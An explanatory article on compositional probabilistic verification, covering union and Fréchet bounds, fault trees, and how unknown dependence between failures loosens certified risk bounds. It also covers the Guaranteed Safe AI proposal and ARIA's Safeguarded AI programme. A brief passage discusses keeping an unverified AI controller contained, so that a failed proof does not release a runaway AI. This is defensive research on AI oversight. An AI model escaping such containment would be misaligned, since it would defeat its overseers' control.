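# Compositional probabilistic verification and the problem of unknown dependence

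## Why large probabilistic models are verified in parts

Compositional probabilistic verification is a family of methods for proving a limit on the probability that a system fails by analysing its parts separately and combining the results. It belongs to formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof rather than testing to establish that a program or machine behaves as its designers intend. Classical formal verification gives a yes-or-no answer, but probabilistic verification gives a number because the systems it deals with are subject to chance events, such as parts wearing out, messages getting lost and pedestrians stepping into the road.

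The proof is always about a world model, which is a mathematical description, here a probabilistic one, of how a system affects its surroundings. The simplest version lists the states the system and its surroundings can be in and, for every state, the probability of each possible next state. A model checker is a program that works through these states and computes the probability of ever reaching a bad one. If nobody knows how some part behaves, the modeller can leave a choice open, and the checker computes the probability under the worst choice.

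### The growth of the state space

A component is a part of a model with stated inputs and outputs that an engineer can analyse separately. If a model has 20 components with 10 states each, there are only 200 component states to list. But a state of the whole system combines one state from each component, so there are 10²⁰ combinations, and each additional component multiplies that number by its own 10 states. A computer that processed a billion combinations per second would need about 3,200 years to go through them all, and storing one eight-byte number for each would take 800 million terabytes.

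This exponential growth with the number of components or variables is called the dimensional blow-up. Model checkers can reduce it by skipping combinations that the system can never reach and by storing repeated patterns once. The savings can be very large in a regular model, but they are not guaranteed in a model whose parts all influence one another. Continuous quantities such as speed or temperature lead to the same problem, because the usual method divides each variable's range into intervals, and 20 variables with 10 intervals each again give 10²⁰ cells.

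Verification in parts aims to pay for the 200 states and avoid the 10²⁰.

### Contracts for a car that has to stop

A car's automatic emergency braking system might consist of a sensor, a controller and a brake. An engineer can study each component alone and write a probabilistic contract for it, a statement that if the component's assumption about its surroundings holds, its guarantee holds with at least a given probability.

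- Sensor: if there is an obstacle ahead and visibility is at least 50 metres, a warning reaches the controller within a tenth of a second, with probability at least 0.999.
- Controller: if the warning arrives in that time, a braking command goes out within another tenth of a second, with probability at least 0.9999.
- Brake: if the command arrives in that time, the car stops short of the obstacle, with probability at least 0.9995.

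The sensor's guarantee is the controller's assumption, and the controller's guarantee is the brake's. Proving a property of the whole system by fitting contracts together like this, so that the components' guarantees discharge one another's assumptions, is assume-guarantee reasoning. (One assumption is left over, about obstacles and visibility, and the world model has to supply it.)

Here, a component fails when its assumption holds but its guarantee does not. The car can hit the obstacle only if at least one of the three components fails, so by the union bound, the probability of a collision is at most the sum of their failure probabilities, 0.001 + 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0016. We can calculate this bound without building the joint model or knowing whether the sensor and the brake tend to fail on the same days.

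The number 0.0016 is a certified bound, which is an upper or lower limit on a probability that either has been proved for a model or holds at a stated statistical confidence. A bound is sound if the true probability in the model lies on the correct side of it. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since 1 is a sound upper bound on every probability. Engineers also want a tight bound, one close to the true value, which for small probabilities means within a small factor of it.

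The braking chain is a series system: it fails if any one component fails. Now suppose the designer fits a camera and a radar in place of the single sensor, and either of them can trigger the brakes. The pair is a redundant system, which fails only if several components fail together. Let each sensor miss an obstacle with probability 0.001. That figure is a marginal probability, the probability of one component's event taken without regard to the others. The chance that both sensors miss depends on their joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of outcomes. Many joint distributions share the same two marginals:

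| Outcome | Independent | Always miss together | Never miss together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0 |
| Only the camera misses | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Only the radar misses | 0.000999 | 0 | 0.001 |
| Neither misses | 0.998001 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| At least one misses | 0.001999 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

Two events are independent if the probability that both occur is the product of their separate probabilities. In that case, knowing that the camera has missed the obstacle does not change the probability that the radar misses it too. Otherwise, the events are dependent. For example, heavy spray from a lorry could blind both sensors at once, which would move the car toward the "always together" column. Such a failure of several components from one shared cause is called a common-cause failure.

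The first and last rows of the table behave very differently. If safety required both sensors to work, the failure probability would lie between 0.001 and 0.002 whatever the dependence, so ignorance would cost a factor of two at most. With the redundant pair, the figure is one in a million under independence and one in a thousand if the sensors always miss together. The two contracts are the same in both cases. (The extremes are instances of the Fréchet bounds, the smallest and largest probability of a combined event that the marginals allow.)

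### Guaranteed safe AI

A thousandfold gap may not matter much for a gadget, but it matters a great deal for the guarantees proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify confidence in powerful AI systems and that developers should have to produce quantitative guarantees. Their framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification describes the acceptable effects mathematically, and the verifier produces a checkable certificate that the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of including too much. Nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly,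 so they suggest leaving human behaviour open and verifying the system against every behaviour in a class.

One proposed scale ranks verifiers from 0 to 10. The low levels are kinds of testing. Level 8 is a search of the possible inputs with a known rate of convergence, level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. The scale's proponents think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

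How low the bound must be depends on the specification, which is supposed to encode society's tolerance for risk, for instance as a curve that sets a permitted yearly frequency for accidents of each size. Dalrymple and colleagues leave the numbers to collective deliberation. Any sensible curve falls steeply as the harm grows, so the permitted probability of a catastrophe will be very small. Suppose it is one in a million per year. If the best certificate anyone can find gives a bound of one in a thousand, the system fails just as it would with no bound at all, even if its true risk is one in a billion.

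Testing cannot establish failure rates that low in a reasonable time. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but even that is generous, because a car with exactly that failure rate would complete the million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. The inference also no longer holds if conditions change, for example if other drivers become more aggressive around automated cars once they are used to them.

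Errors in the world model also count against the same small risk budget. By the paper's calculation, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a billion and a million steps, model error alone leaves a risk of about one in a thousand. The formula requires ε to bound the probability of an error at each step given that none has happened before. Without that condition, the union bound still gives 1 − nε, which is practically the same number here. Not knowing how the steps depend on one another therefore barely weakens the guarantee for this series system.

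The proposal uses redundancy to reach very small failure probabilities. If two redundant components each fail at a rate of at most 1/n, and the failures are independent, both fail together at a rate of at most 1/n². Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for object detection with lidar, cameras and radar, and for several AI models that screen the same inputs for malicious requests. They state the independence condition explicitly. With n at 1,000, that condition lowers the bound from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the components' individual failure rates cannot establish that it holds.

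The framework also relies on composition for its proofs. Following earlier work by the computer scientist Sanjit Seshia, one of its co-authors, it would break the proof obligation for the whole system into smaller obligations for the components. However, many AI components have no formal specification to prove. For example, one can specify what a safe car does without being able to specify what a correct object detector does. The proposed remedy is to automatically infer the division into components and the contracts at their interfaces.

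Some researchers outside the original group share this hope. In *Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) listed building systems from smaller verified components as a research direction. They compared the hoped-for risk bounds with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but judged that existing methods could not give strong assurances about how frontier AI systems behave.

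### Sound but too loose

In a forum post, *A list of core AI safety problems* (Dalrymple, 2023), David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 paper, conceded that no one will ever know enough about the world to prove that a catastrophe cannot happen by an unlucky coincidence. He proposed using model checking to guarantee limits on its probability instead. A commenter replied that this was infeasible even in principle. The tools first build a Markov chain, a model of states and transition probabilities, by querying the neural network that controls the system, and the real world has far too many states and actions for that. Stopping when the computing budget runs out would leave some of them out, while lumping states together into a coarser model would make the result depend on how well the lumping was done.

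Dalrymple accepted much of this, including the trade-off between computing time and the tightness of the bound, but disagreed about soundness. He argued that a finite computation can give a sound bound even for a model with uncountably many states, though the bound might be too loose to justify trusting the proposed AI controller. In that case, the controller would stay contained, and the project would fail without releasing a runaway AI.

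That is a fair answer about safety but a weaker one about usefulness, because a method that rejects every system is also safe. The proposal is worth having only if good systems can pass. Dalrymple did not expect existing model-checking methods to scale well and thought that AI would have to help search for proofs. He said this relied on a good framework for building world models out of parts, which he called the hard part. In another comment, Dalrymple, who posts as davidad, put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

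### Composition in the Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple went on to direct a research programme on the hard part. The programme, Safeguarded AI, is backed by £59 million, according to the *Safeguarded AI* page of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. In its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), Dalrymple called for a common language in which specialists could model different domains and join their models. For example, a lockdown in an epidemic model would change the demand in a model of the power grid.

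Each certificate in that thesis is effectively a probabilistic contract, which guarantees that if some precondition A is true of a subsystem at time t₀, then the probability that a postcondition B is true at time t₁ lies within a certain range. Whether such contracts could be combined was an open question. Dalrymple listed as a research problem whether a construction from category theory, the mathematics of how structures fit together, could assemble a global safety proof from safety proofs of the components. In *Programme Discussion Report*, Dalrymple (2024) summarises a two-day meeting in March 2024 whose participants were still looking for a route to "tractable compositional verification". They considered imprecise reachability probabilities the most critical thing to model. These are chances of reaching a state that are known only to lie in some set. Unknown dependence fits that description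 well, because it amounts to a set of joint distributions with no reason to prefer one over another.

ARIA has since cancelled the plan's specialised machine-learning work. In an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving so fast that this work no longer seemed worth funding separately. The new programme director, Ammann, set out the current thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Under it, ARIA is moving the cancelled work's £18 million into open-source tools that fleets of AI agents can use to write models and proofs, and is funding applications of these tools, starting with cybersecurity. Ammann also thinks timely international agreement is now less likely on the original plan, under which powerful AI would act only through verified gatekeepers.

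Composition remained part of the programme after the change. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, several of them on probabilistic systems and the algebra of joining them. Ammann names operators for composing models and a library of composability results among the planned results. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

As the first thesis defines it, a contract for one subsystem sets a range for that subsystem's probability of failure. If two safeguards protect against the same disaster, their contracts give a range for each safeguard separately, but the disaster happens when both fail. Local contracts remove the 10²⁰ joint states from the calculation, but those states also recorded which failures occur together. This leaves open how much of that information a tight bound needs, and whether anyone can recover it without building the large model.

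## What component probabilities alone prove about the whole system

A verifier who has proved a failure probability for every component can use these marginal probabilities to bound the failure probability of the whole system, even without knowing which failures coincide. The reasoning is the same as in a counting problem. If 70 of 100 men wear coats and 80 wear waistcoats, then at most 70 can wear both, and at least 50 must, because only 30 lack a coat and only 20 lack a waistcoat.

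George Boole worked out limits of this kind for probabilities in 1854 and credited the lower limit to Augustus De Morgan. Maurice Fréchet derived the inequalities explicitly in *Généralisation du théorème des probabilités totales* (1935). Wassily Hoeffding, then working in Germany, found the corresponding bounds for distribution functions in 1940. According to the memoir *Wassily Hoeffding*, few people abroad knew of his results because of the war and the obscurity of the university series in which he published, and others rediscovered some of them years later. The bounds are now named after both Fréchet and Hoeffding.

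### The bounds and the joint distributions that reach them

Let m events have probabilities p₁, …, pₘ. Whatever their dependence,

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all occur) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

max(p₁, …, pₘ) ≤ P(at least one occurs) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₘ)

Two of these limits follow immediately, because all the events can occur only if the least likely one does, and at least one occurs whenever the most likely one does. The upper limit in the second line is the union bound. Adding the separate probabilities counts each outcome once for every event that occurs in it, so the sum can be larger than the probability that at least one event occurs, but never smaller.

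The lower limit in the first line comes from applying the union bound again, this time to the events' complements. Event i fails to occur with probability 1 − pᵢ, so the probability that at least one event fails is at most m − (p₁ + … + pₘ). Subtracting this from 1 gives the limit.

These limits are sharp, meaning that for each one, some joint distribution with the given marginals reaches it exactly. Fréchet (1940), in *Conditions d'existence de systèmes d'événements associés à certaines probabilités*, asked which lists of numbers can be the probabilities of some system of events, and built the events from pieces of a line segment. The same method gives a single joint distribution that reaches two of the four limits. If a point is picked at random on a segment of length 1, and event i occurs when the point lies within the first pᵢ of the segment, then each event has the right probability.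 The pieces are nested, so all the events occur with probability min(p₁, …, pₘ) and at least one occurs with probability max(p₁, …, pₘ).

Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) reach the other two limits by bending the segment into a circle in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, a paper on contracts for chains of AI agents. Arcs of lengths p₁, …, pₘ lie end to end around the circle, and event i occurs if the random point hits arc i. If the lengths add up to less than 1, the arcs do not overlap, and at least one event occurs with probability exactly p₁ + … + pₘ. If they add up to more, the arcs cover the whole circle and some event always occurs. For the lower limit on "all occur", the arcs have lengths 1 − pᵢ, and event i occurs if the point misses arc i.

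A verifier who knows only the marginals cannot tell which of these distributions is real, so any tighter limit would be false for at least one of them. Every probability in between is also possible, because tossing a suitably biased coin to choose between the two extreme distributions produces it without changing the marginals. Narrowing the range therefore requires further information about the joint distribution, rather than more computing time or a cleverer proof.

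### Series systems and the risk budget

If each of the 100 components in a series system fails with probability at most 10⁻⁸, then by the union bound the system fails with probability at most 10⁻⁶. If every component fails with probability exactly 10⁻⁸ and the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)¹⁰⁰, which is smaller than the bound by about half a part in a million.

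The union bound also stays fairly close to the failure probability under independence for less reliable systems. If the component failure probabilities add up to s and failures are independent, the system fails with probability at least 1 − e⁻ˢ. The union bound is then at most about 0.5% too high at s = 0.01 and 5% too high at s = 0.1. The overestimate is largest at s = 1, where the bound is 1 and the true probability may be as low as 0.63.

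Dependent failures can make the union bound looser than that. If all 100 components always fail together, the system fails with probability 10⁻⁸ and the bound is 100 times too high. The bound never underestimates the failure probability, and it overestimates it by at most a factor equal to the number of components. But a series system with many components and one dominant shared cause of failure is an exception to the rule that unknown dependence matters little in series.

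The lower bound on joint success can become useless when components fail often. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that it is zero whenever the mean reliability of the m components is 1 − 1/m or less. For four components that each work with probability 0.75, the lower bound is zero, although all four would work 32% of the time if they were independent. With 100 components, the mean reliability has to exceed 0.99 for the bound to be above zero. This is a practical problem for AI agents. In one of the paper's experimental conditions, agents met their contracts on about 61% of missions, so the lower bound for a chain of three such agents is zero.

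The union bound also shows how to divide a risk threshold among components. If the system may fail with probability at most θ, the designer gives each component a share of θ, and its contract must keep its failure probability within that share. Equal shares among m components are θ/m, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ leaves 10⁻⁸ for each of 100 components. Unequal shares also work if they add up to no more than θ. If they add up to more, some joint distribution of failures exceeds the threshold even though every component stays within its share. Assuming independence would enlarge each of the 100 equal shares by only about half a part in a million.

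Unequal shares make sense because some components are cheaper to improve than others. In the braking chain, even perfecting the controller and the brake would not halve the total of 0.0016, because the sensor alone accounts for 0.001.

A tester can divide the permitted statistical error in the same way. Bhardwaj and colleagues estimate several probabilities from one set of test missions and give each estimate an equal share of the error. By the union bound, all the confidence intervals then hold simultaneously at the required level, even though the estimates share data. To support a failure probability below 10⁻⁶ at 95% confidence, a tester of the whole series system needs about 3 million independent trials without a failure. To support 10⁻⁸ for each of 100 components, with the 5% error divided among them, the tester needs about 760 million such trials per component, so contracts with bounds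 that small have to come mainly from proof. Dividing the error raises the number of trials by a factor of only 2.5, while dividing the risk raises it by a factor of 100.

### Redundant systems

Suppose three redundant safeguards each fail with probability 10⁻³. If they are independent, all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁹. If we know only the individual probabilities, the best upper bound we can prove is 10⁻³, a million times higher, because the safeguards might always fail together. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same failure probability would lower the probability under independence to 10⁻¹² but leave the upper bound at 10⁻³.

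A risk budget for a redundant system therefore cannot be divided among its safeguards. The upper limit on the system's failure probability is the smallest of the safeguards' failure probabilities, so certifying 10⁻⁹ requires one safeguard that achieves 10⁻⁹ by itself. The others may add a great deal of protection, but their failure probabilities alone cannot prove it.

Voting systems lie between series and redundant systems. Consider a system of three sensors, each wrong with probability 0.001, that fails when at least two are wrong. The average number of wrong sensors is 0.003. Since each system failure involves at least two wrong sensors, the system fails with probability at most half that average, or 0.0015. Arcs that cover part of the circle exactly twice show that this bound is also sharp. If the sensors failed independently, the probability of system failure would be about 3 × 10⁻⁶.

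Real systems combine these patterns. Suppose a plant will face 50 hazards over its life, each with its own two safeguards, and a hazard causes a disaster only if both fail. If each safeguard fails with probability 0.001, both safeguards in a pair could fail together with probability as high as 0.001, so the union bound over the 50 hazards limits the probability of a disaster to 0.05. If the failures are independent, the probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

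| System | Independent failures | Guaranteed by the marginals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 components in series, 10⁻⁸ each | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Vote of three sensors, 10⁻³ each | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 500 |
| 50 hazards with two safeguards each, 10⁻³ each | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻² | 1,000 |
| Three redundant safeguards, 10⁻³ each | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 1,000,000 |

In the plant, the bound is loose only because the dependence within each pair of safeguards is unknown. If the verifier could show that each pair fails together with probability at most 10⁻⁶, the union bound would give 5 × 10⁻⁵ without any assumption about how safeguards against different hazards depend on one another. This would take 50 extra numbers, while the full joint distribution of the 100 safeguards has 2¹⁰⁰ entries, so a tight bound can need far less information than the full distribution. But the verifier would have to get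 those 50 numbers from a source other than the safeguards' separate contracts.

Reliability engineers usually draw such systems as fault trees, in which AND and OR gates combine basic events, such as the failure of a pump, into a top event, the failure of the system. In *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams*, Jimenez-Roa, Heskes and Stoelinga (2023) work through a tree for a seal that can fail in two ways. The first requires two basic events together and has probability 10⁻⁶ if those events are independent. The second requires two other basic events and at least two of three further ones, which gives about 3 × 10⁻¹². They add the two probabilities and get about 10⁻⁶.

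If every basic event in that tree has probability 0.001 and nobody knows how the events depend on each other, each of the two ways the seal can fail can have probability 0.001. The seal can then fail with probability 0.002, which is 2,000 times higher. The engineer's priorities also change, because a combination that looked hundreds of thousands of times less likely than the other might be just as likely.

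### Which way multiplication errs

Jimenez-Roa and colleagues list the independence assumption among the limitations of fault trees and note that it does not always hold. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) still follows the standard practice of treating all basic events as independent when it defines system unreliability, on the ground that the gates capture every dependency. It is reasonable to draw the tree so that they do. An engineer who knows that two pumps share a power supply should add the supply as a separate basic event, but can add only the shared causes that somebody has thought of.

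Analysts also assume independence outside fault trees. In *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, Iskandar (2026) calls it a very common assumption that is rarely examined, even in a field that otherwise takes care to represent its ignorance as ranges. In Iskandar's example of a risk decision model, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence gave narrower ranges of plausible outcomes. Fréchet called the assumption "si commode mais si étroite" (so convenient but so narrow), and Boole had doubts in 1854 about treating the opinions of witnesses and judges as independent.

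For two components, it is easy to calculate the direction of the error. Let the failure probabilities be q₁ and q₂, and let c be their covariance, which is the amount by which the probability of a double failure exceeds the product q₁q₂. Then

P(both fail) = q₁q₂ + c

P(at least one fails) = q₁ + q₂ − q₁q₂ − c

Positive dependence means that c is greater than zero. Multiplication then overestimates the failure probability of a two-component series system and underestimates that of a redundant pair. The absolute error is the same in both cases, but the relative error differs. If the camera and radar in the braking example always miss together, a system that needs both sensors is half as likely to fail as it would be if they missed independently, while the redundant pair is a thousand times as likely to fail.

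Negative dependence has the opposite effects, but rare failures leave almost no room for it, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Boolean Operators for Uncertainty Logic*, express the covariance through the correlation coefficient ρ, which normally ranges from −1 to 1:

P(A and B) = P(A)P(B) + ρ√(P(A)(1 − P(A))P(B)(1 − P(B)))

The marginal probabilities restrict the correlation ρ. With probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, ρ must lie between −0.327 and 0.763, and putting −1 into the formula would give a negative joint probability. With two failure probabilities of 0.001, the range is about −0.001 to 1. Independence is therefore close to the bottom of the range, so almost any error in assuming it means that the redundant pair is more likely to fail than calculated. A correlation of 0.01, which an analyst might dismiss as noise, makes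 a double failure 11 times as likely as it would be under independence.

With three or more components, the direction of the error is harder to predict. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the difference between a series system's reliability and the product of its components' reliabilities is a positively weighted sum of covariances, each between one component's success and the joint success of all the later ones. They conclude that for series systems "dependence only helps", but positive correlation between every pair of components does not guarantee this.

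Three components can all work together less often than independence would predict, even when every pair is positively correlated. Suppose that in 90% of missions, either all three components fail or exactly two work, with the four combinations equally likely. In the other 10%, either all three work or all three fail, with equal probability. Each component then works half the time, and any two work together 27.5% of the time, more than the 25% expected under independence. But all three work in only 5% of missions, while the product of their individual probabilities is 12.5%.

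The union bound avoids this problem, and for rare failures in series it is almost as strong as the bound that independence gives. In an early theory of probabilistic contracts, *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008), the guarantee for two combined components is the product of their separate guarantees, and the proof requires that they share no random inputs. For the braking system's sensor and controller, the product is 0.999 × 0.9999 = 0.9989001. The union bound gives 0.9989 without this requirement, so independence improves the guarantee by only 0.0000001.

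### What gets lost at each gate

The Fréchet bounds apply to a single AND or OR gate, but a real fault tree may have hundreds of gates. The obvious method is to work upwards, computing an interval for each gate and using it as an input to the next. Miralles-Dolz and colleagues do this by building every logical operation from AND and NOT. When nothing is known about the correlation between the inputs, their AND gate returns the Fréchet interval.

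This method is sound because each gate's interval contains the true probability whatever the dependence. It is also sharp if every basic event appears only once in the tree, because the inputs to a gate then depend on separate sets of basic events. One can take the worst joint distribution for each set and then couple the inputs in the way that is worst for the gate, without changing the distribution within any set.

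The method loses information when an event appears twice. Consider the expression (A and B) or (A and not B), where A and B both have probability 0.5. Each AND gate gives an interval from 0 to 0.5, and the OR gate combines them into an interval from 0 to 1, which rules nothing out. But the expression is true exactly when A is, so its probability is 0.5. The OR gate receives only the two intervals, which don't record that the two halves can never be true together or that their probabilities always add up to 0.5. Treating the inputs to every gate as independent gives 0.4375, which is wrong even when A and B are independent.

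The loss can be large in a safety case. Suppose the plant with 50 hazards has only two safeguards in total, which both protect against every hazard, and each is either working or broken for the whole period. A disaster then requires both to be broken, which has probability at most 0.001. Treating each hazard as a separate AND gate and adding the results gives 0.05 again, because the calculation counts the same double failure 50 times.

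Multiplying probabilities is more dangerous when an event appears more than once in the tree, because the result can be too low. Suppose two redundant controllers each fail with probability 0.001 and share a power supply that fails with probability 0.0001. An engineer might draw the tree so that each channel fails if its controller or the power supply fails, and the system fails if both channels fail. Multiplying the two channel probabilities gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶. But the power supply alone disables both channels with probability 10⁻⁴, so the result is about 80 times too low, even if the two controllers and the power supply are all independent. The Fréchet intervals give an upper limit of 0.0011 for the same tree, which is loose but sound, and in this case is the best limit the three marginals allow.

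Sometimes the engineer can rewrite a tree so that the repeated event appears only once. Here, the system fails if the power supply fails or both controllers do. When no such rewriting exists, a linear program over all joint distributions will find the sharp bound, but it has one unknown for every combination of basic events, so a tree with 100 basic events requires 2¹⁰⁰ unknowns.

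## What partial knowledge of dependence adds to the proof

A verifier often knows something about how failures depend on one another without knowing the whole joint distribution. Two pumps may have run side by side for years, which gives an estimate of how often they fail together, or a designer may know that the same weather degrades two sensors. Boole asked in 1854 what such incomplete information implies about the probability of a combined event. The logician Theodore Hailperin showed in 1965 that linear programming gives the exact bounds on that probability.

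### Boole's problem as a linear program

A linear program finds the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum of unknowns, subject to linear equations and inequalities. In Boole's problem, the unknowns are the probabilities of the 2ᵐ combinations of outcomes for m components. They can't be negative, and they add up to 1. Each marginal probability is the sum of the unknowns for the combinations in which that component fails, and each pair probability is the sum for the combinations in which both fail. The system's failure probability is also a sum of unknowns, so its maximum and minimum under these constraints are the sharp limits. If the verifier has only upper limits on the marginals and pairs, as contracts usually provide, some equations become inequalities, but the program is still linear.

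Three components are few enough to do this by hand. Let each fail with probability q = 0.001, and let each pair fail together with probability r = 0.00001, ten times the figure for independent failures. There are eight unknowns and seven equations: three for the marginals, three for the pairs and one for the total. This leaves a single free number, the probability t that all three fail. The other probabilities follow from it:

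- Two particular components fail and the third works: r − t
- One particular component fails and the others work: q − 2r + t
- None fails: 1 − 3q + 3r − t

None of these can be negative. The first gives t ≤ r, and the second gives t ≥ 2r − q, which is below zero here and so adds nothing. Hence t can be anything from 0 to 0.00001. Substituting the two extremes gives the limits for every system built from these components:

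| System fails when | Marginals alone | Marginals and pairs | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three fail | 0 to 10⁻³ | 0 to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |
| At least two fail | 0 to 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| At least one fails | 10⁻³ to 3 × 10⁻³ | 2.97 × 10⁻³ to 2.98 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻³ |

Three extra numbers lower the upper limit for the redundant system a hundredfold and determine the voting system's failure probability to within a factor of three. But they constrain the probability of a triple failure only loosely. Even if every pair were exactly independent, with r = 10⁻⁶, all three components could fail together with probability 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the figure for full independence. This would happen if every double failure came from one shared cause that always disabled the third component too.

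### Bounds that avoid the full program

The program doubles in size with every added component. A computer can solve it for 20 components, which give about a million unknowns, but not for 100. The analysis of dependence therefore reintroduces the exponential growth that verifying the system in parts was meant to avoid.

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. In *Optimal Union Probability Interval Is NP-Hard*, Kaski, Mannila and Mohapatra (2026) proved that, given only the probabilities of single events and pairs of events, it is NP-hard to compute either the smallest or the largest probability that at least one event occurs. An efficient algorithm for an NP-hard problem would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody has found one. Earlier work had shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether a list of single and pair probabilities is consistent.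 The new theorem applies even when the probabilities are known to be consistent, as they are when a verifier takes them from a real system.

The proof for the smallest probability uses graph colouring. There are n points, some of them joined by lines, and each point has an event with probability 1/n. The events of two joined points never occur together. The probability of at least one event is smallest when the events overlap as much as possible, but events can overlap only if no lines join their points. Finding the best overlap is equivalent to colouring the points so that joined ones differ, with fractions of a colour allowed. Computing the minimum number of colours is NP-hard even when fractions are allowed.

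The result also applies to redundant systems. All the safeguards fail exactly when none of them works, and if we know the probability that each safeguard fails and that each pair fails together, we can calculate the corresponding probabilities that they work.

The theorem concerns the sharp limits for arbitrary inputs, so a verifier can still look for bounds that are sound but not always sharp. One way is to choose a weight for each known probability so that, for every combination of outcomes, the weights of the listed events that occur add up to at least 1 if the system fails and at least 0 otherwise. Multiplying each probability by its weight and adding the results then gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) describes this as the dual of Boole's program. Finding the best weights means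 satisfying 2ᵐ conditions, but for simple choices of weights a short argument covers them all.

For instance, one component can be chosen as a hub. The probability that at least one component fails is then at most the sum of all the failure probabilities, minus the sum of the probabilities that each other component fails together with the hub. This holds because, in any outcome where the hub fails, every other failure is added once and subtracted once, leaving exactly 1. If the hub does not fail, nothing is subtracted, so the total is the number of failures, which is at least 1 whenever any component fails.

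This bound helps when one shared cause dominates failures in a series system. If 100 equally reliable components always fail together, the union bound is 100 times the true failure probability. Subtracting the 99 pair probabilities makes it exact, and the verifier needs only those 99 of the 4,950 pairs. This improvement depends on proving that failures often coincide, but a redundant system needs proof that they rarely do.

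Knowing that all pairs of components are independent improves the failure bound only a little for components in series. Ramachandra and Natarajan proved that, under pairwise independence, the hub bound is sharp if the hub is the component most likely to fail, and that the union bound is at most 4/3 of the hub bound. The ratio reaches 4/3 for two components that each fail half the time, where the union bound is 1 and the true probability is 0.75.

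Another way to shrink the program is to track only how many components fail, not which ones. This reduces the 2ᵐ unknowns to m + 1. The constraints are then sums of probabilities called binomial moments, such as the average number of failures and the average number of failed pairs. *On the probability of Boolean functions of events* (2020) contrasts programs that use these sums with programs that use every individual probability. *Lower Bounds on the Probability of a Finite Union of Events* (2014) uses an intermediate amount of information, with one sum of pair probabilities for each event. Summing probabilities discards information, so these bounds are generally weaker.

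If all the components have the same failure probability and every pair is independent, the totals give as tight a limit as the separate component and pair probabilities. Consider 100 such components that each fail with probability 0.01, in a system that fails when at least ten of them fail. There are 4,950 pairs, so the average number of failed pairs is 0.495. Ten failures make 45 failed pairs, so the probability of system failure is at most 0.495/45 = 0.011. No lower limit is possible from this information, because the system can reach 0.011. Suppose that exactly ten randomly chosen components fail with probability 0.011, exactly one fails with probability 0.89, and none fail otherwise. Each component then fails with probability 0.01, every pair is independent, and the system fails with probability 0.011. This limit is about nine times lower than the marginals' limit of 0.1, but more than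 100,000 times higher than the failure probability under full independence, which is about 8 × 10⁻⁸.

Dividing the system into groups can work much better. For the plant with 50 separate pairs of safeguards, a verifier can solve a separate program with four unknowns for each pair, or 200 unknowns in total, and combine the results with the union bound. This requires small redundant groups that do not overlap, and a reliable limit on how often the members of each group fail together.

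### Knowing the shared cause

Such a limit could come from a model of the safeguards' shared cause of failure. Suppose the weather is bad 1% of the time, and each of two safeguards fails with probability 0.5 in bad weather and 0.0001 in good weather. Each safeguard's marginal failure probability is then 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 0.0051.

| What the verifier uses | Probability that both fail |
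|---|---|
| Marginals, assuming independence | 0.000026 |
| Weather, assuming independence in each kind of weather | 0.0025 |
| Marginals alone | at most 0.0051 |
| Weather, with no assumption about dependence | at most 0.0051 |

The second row assumes conditional independence, which means that the events are independent once some third quantity has a fixed value. If that is correct, the true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² + 0.99 × 0.0001², which is almost exactly 0.0025. Multiplying the marginals gives a figure 96 times too low, while the Fréchet limit is only twice too high. The crude bound is nearly tight here because the second safeguard fails 49% of the time when the first one does. (Beta-factor models, which reliability engineers fit to operating records, use a fraction of this kind.)

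The last row shows that knowing about the weather does not help by itself. In bad weather the two safeguards can both fail with probability up to 0.5, and in good weather with probability up to 0.0001. Weighting these limits by the probability of each kind of weather gives 0.0051 again. This always happens for identical safeguards, because the limit in each kind of weather is the failure probability of either safeguard, and these average to the marginal failure probability. The whole improvement from 0.0051 to 0.0025 comes from conditional independence.

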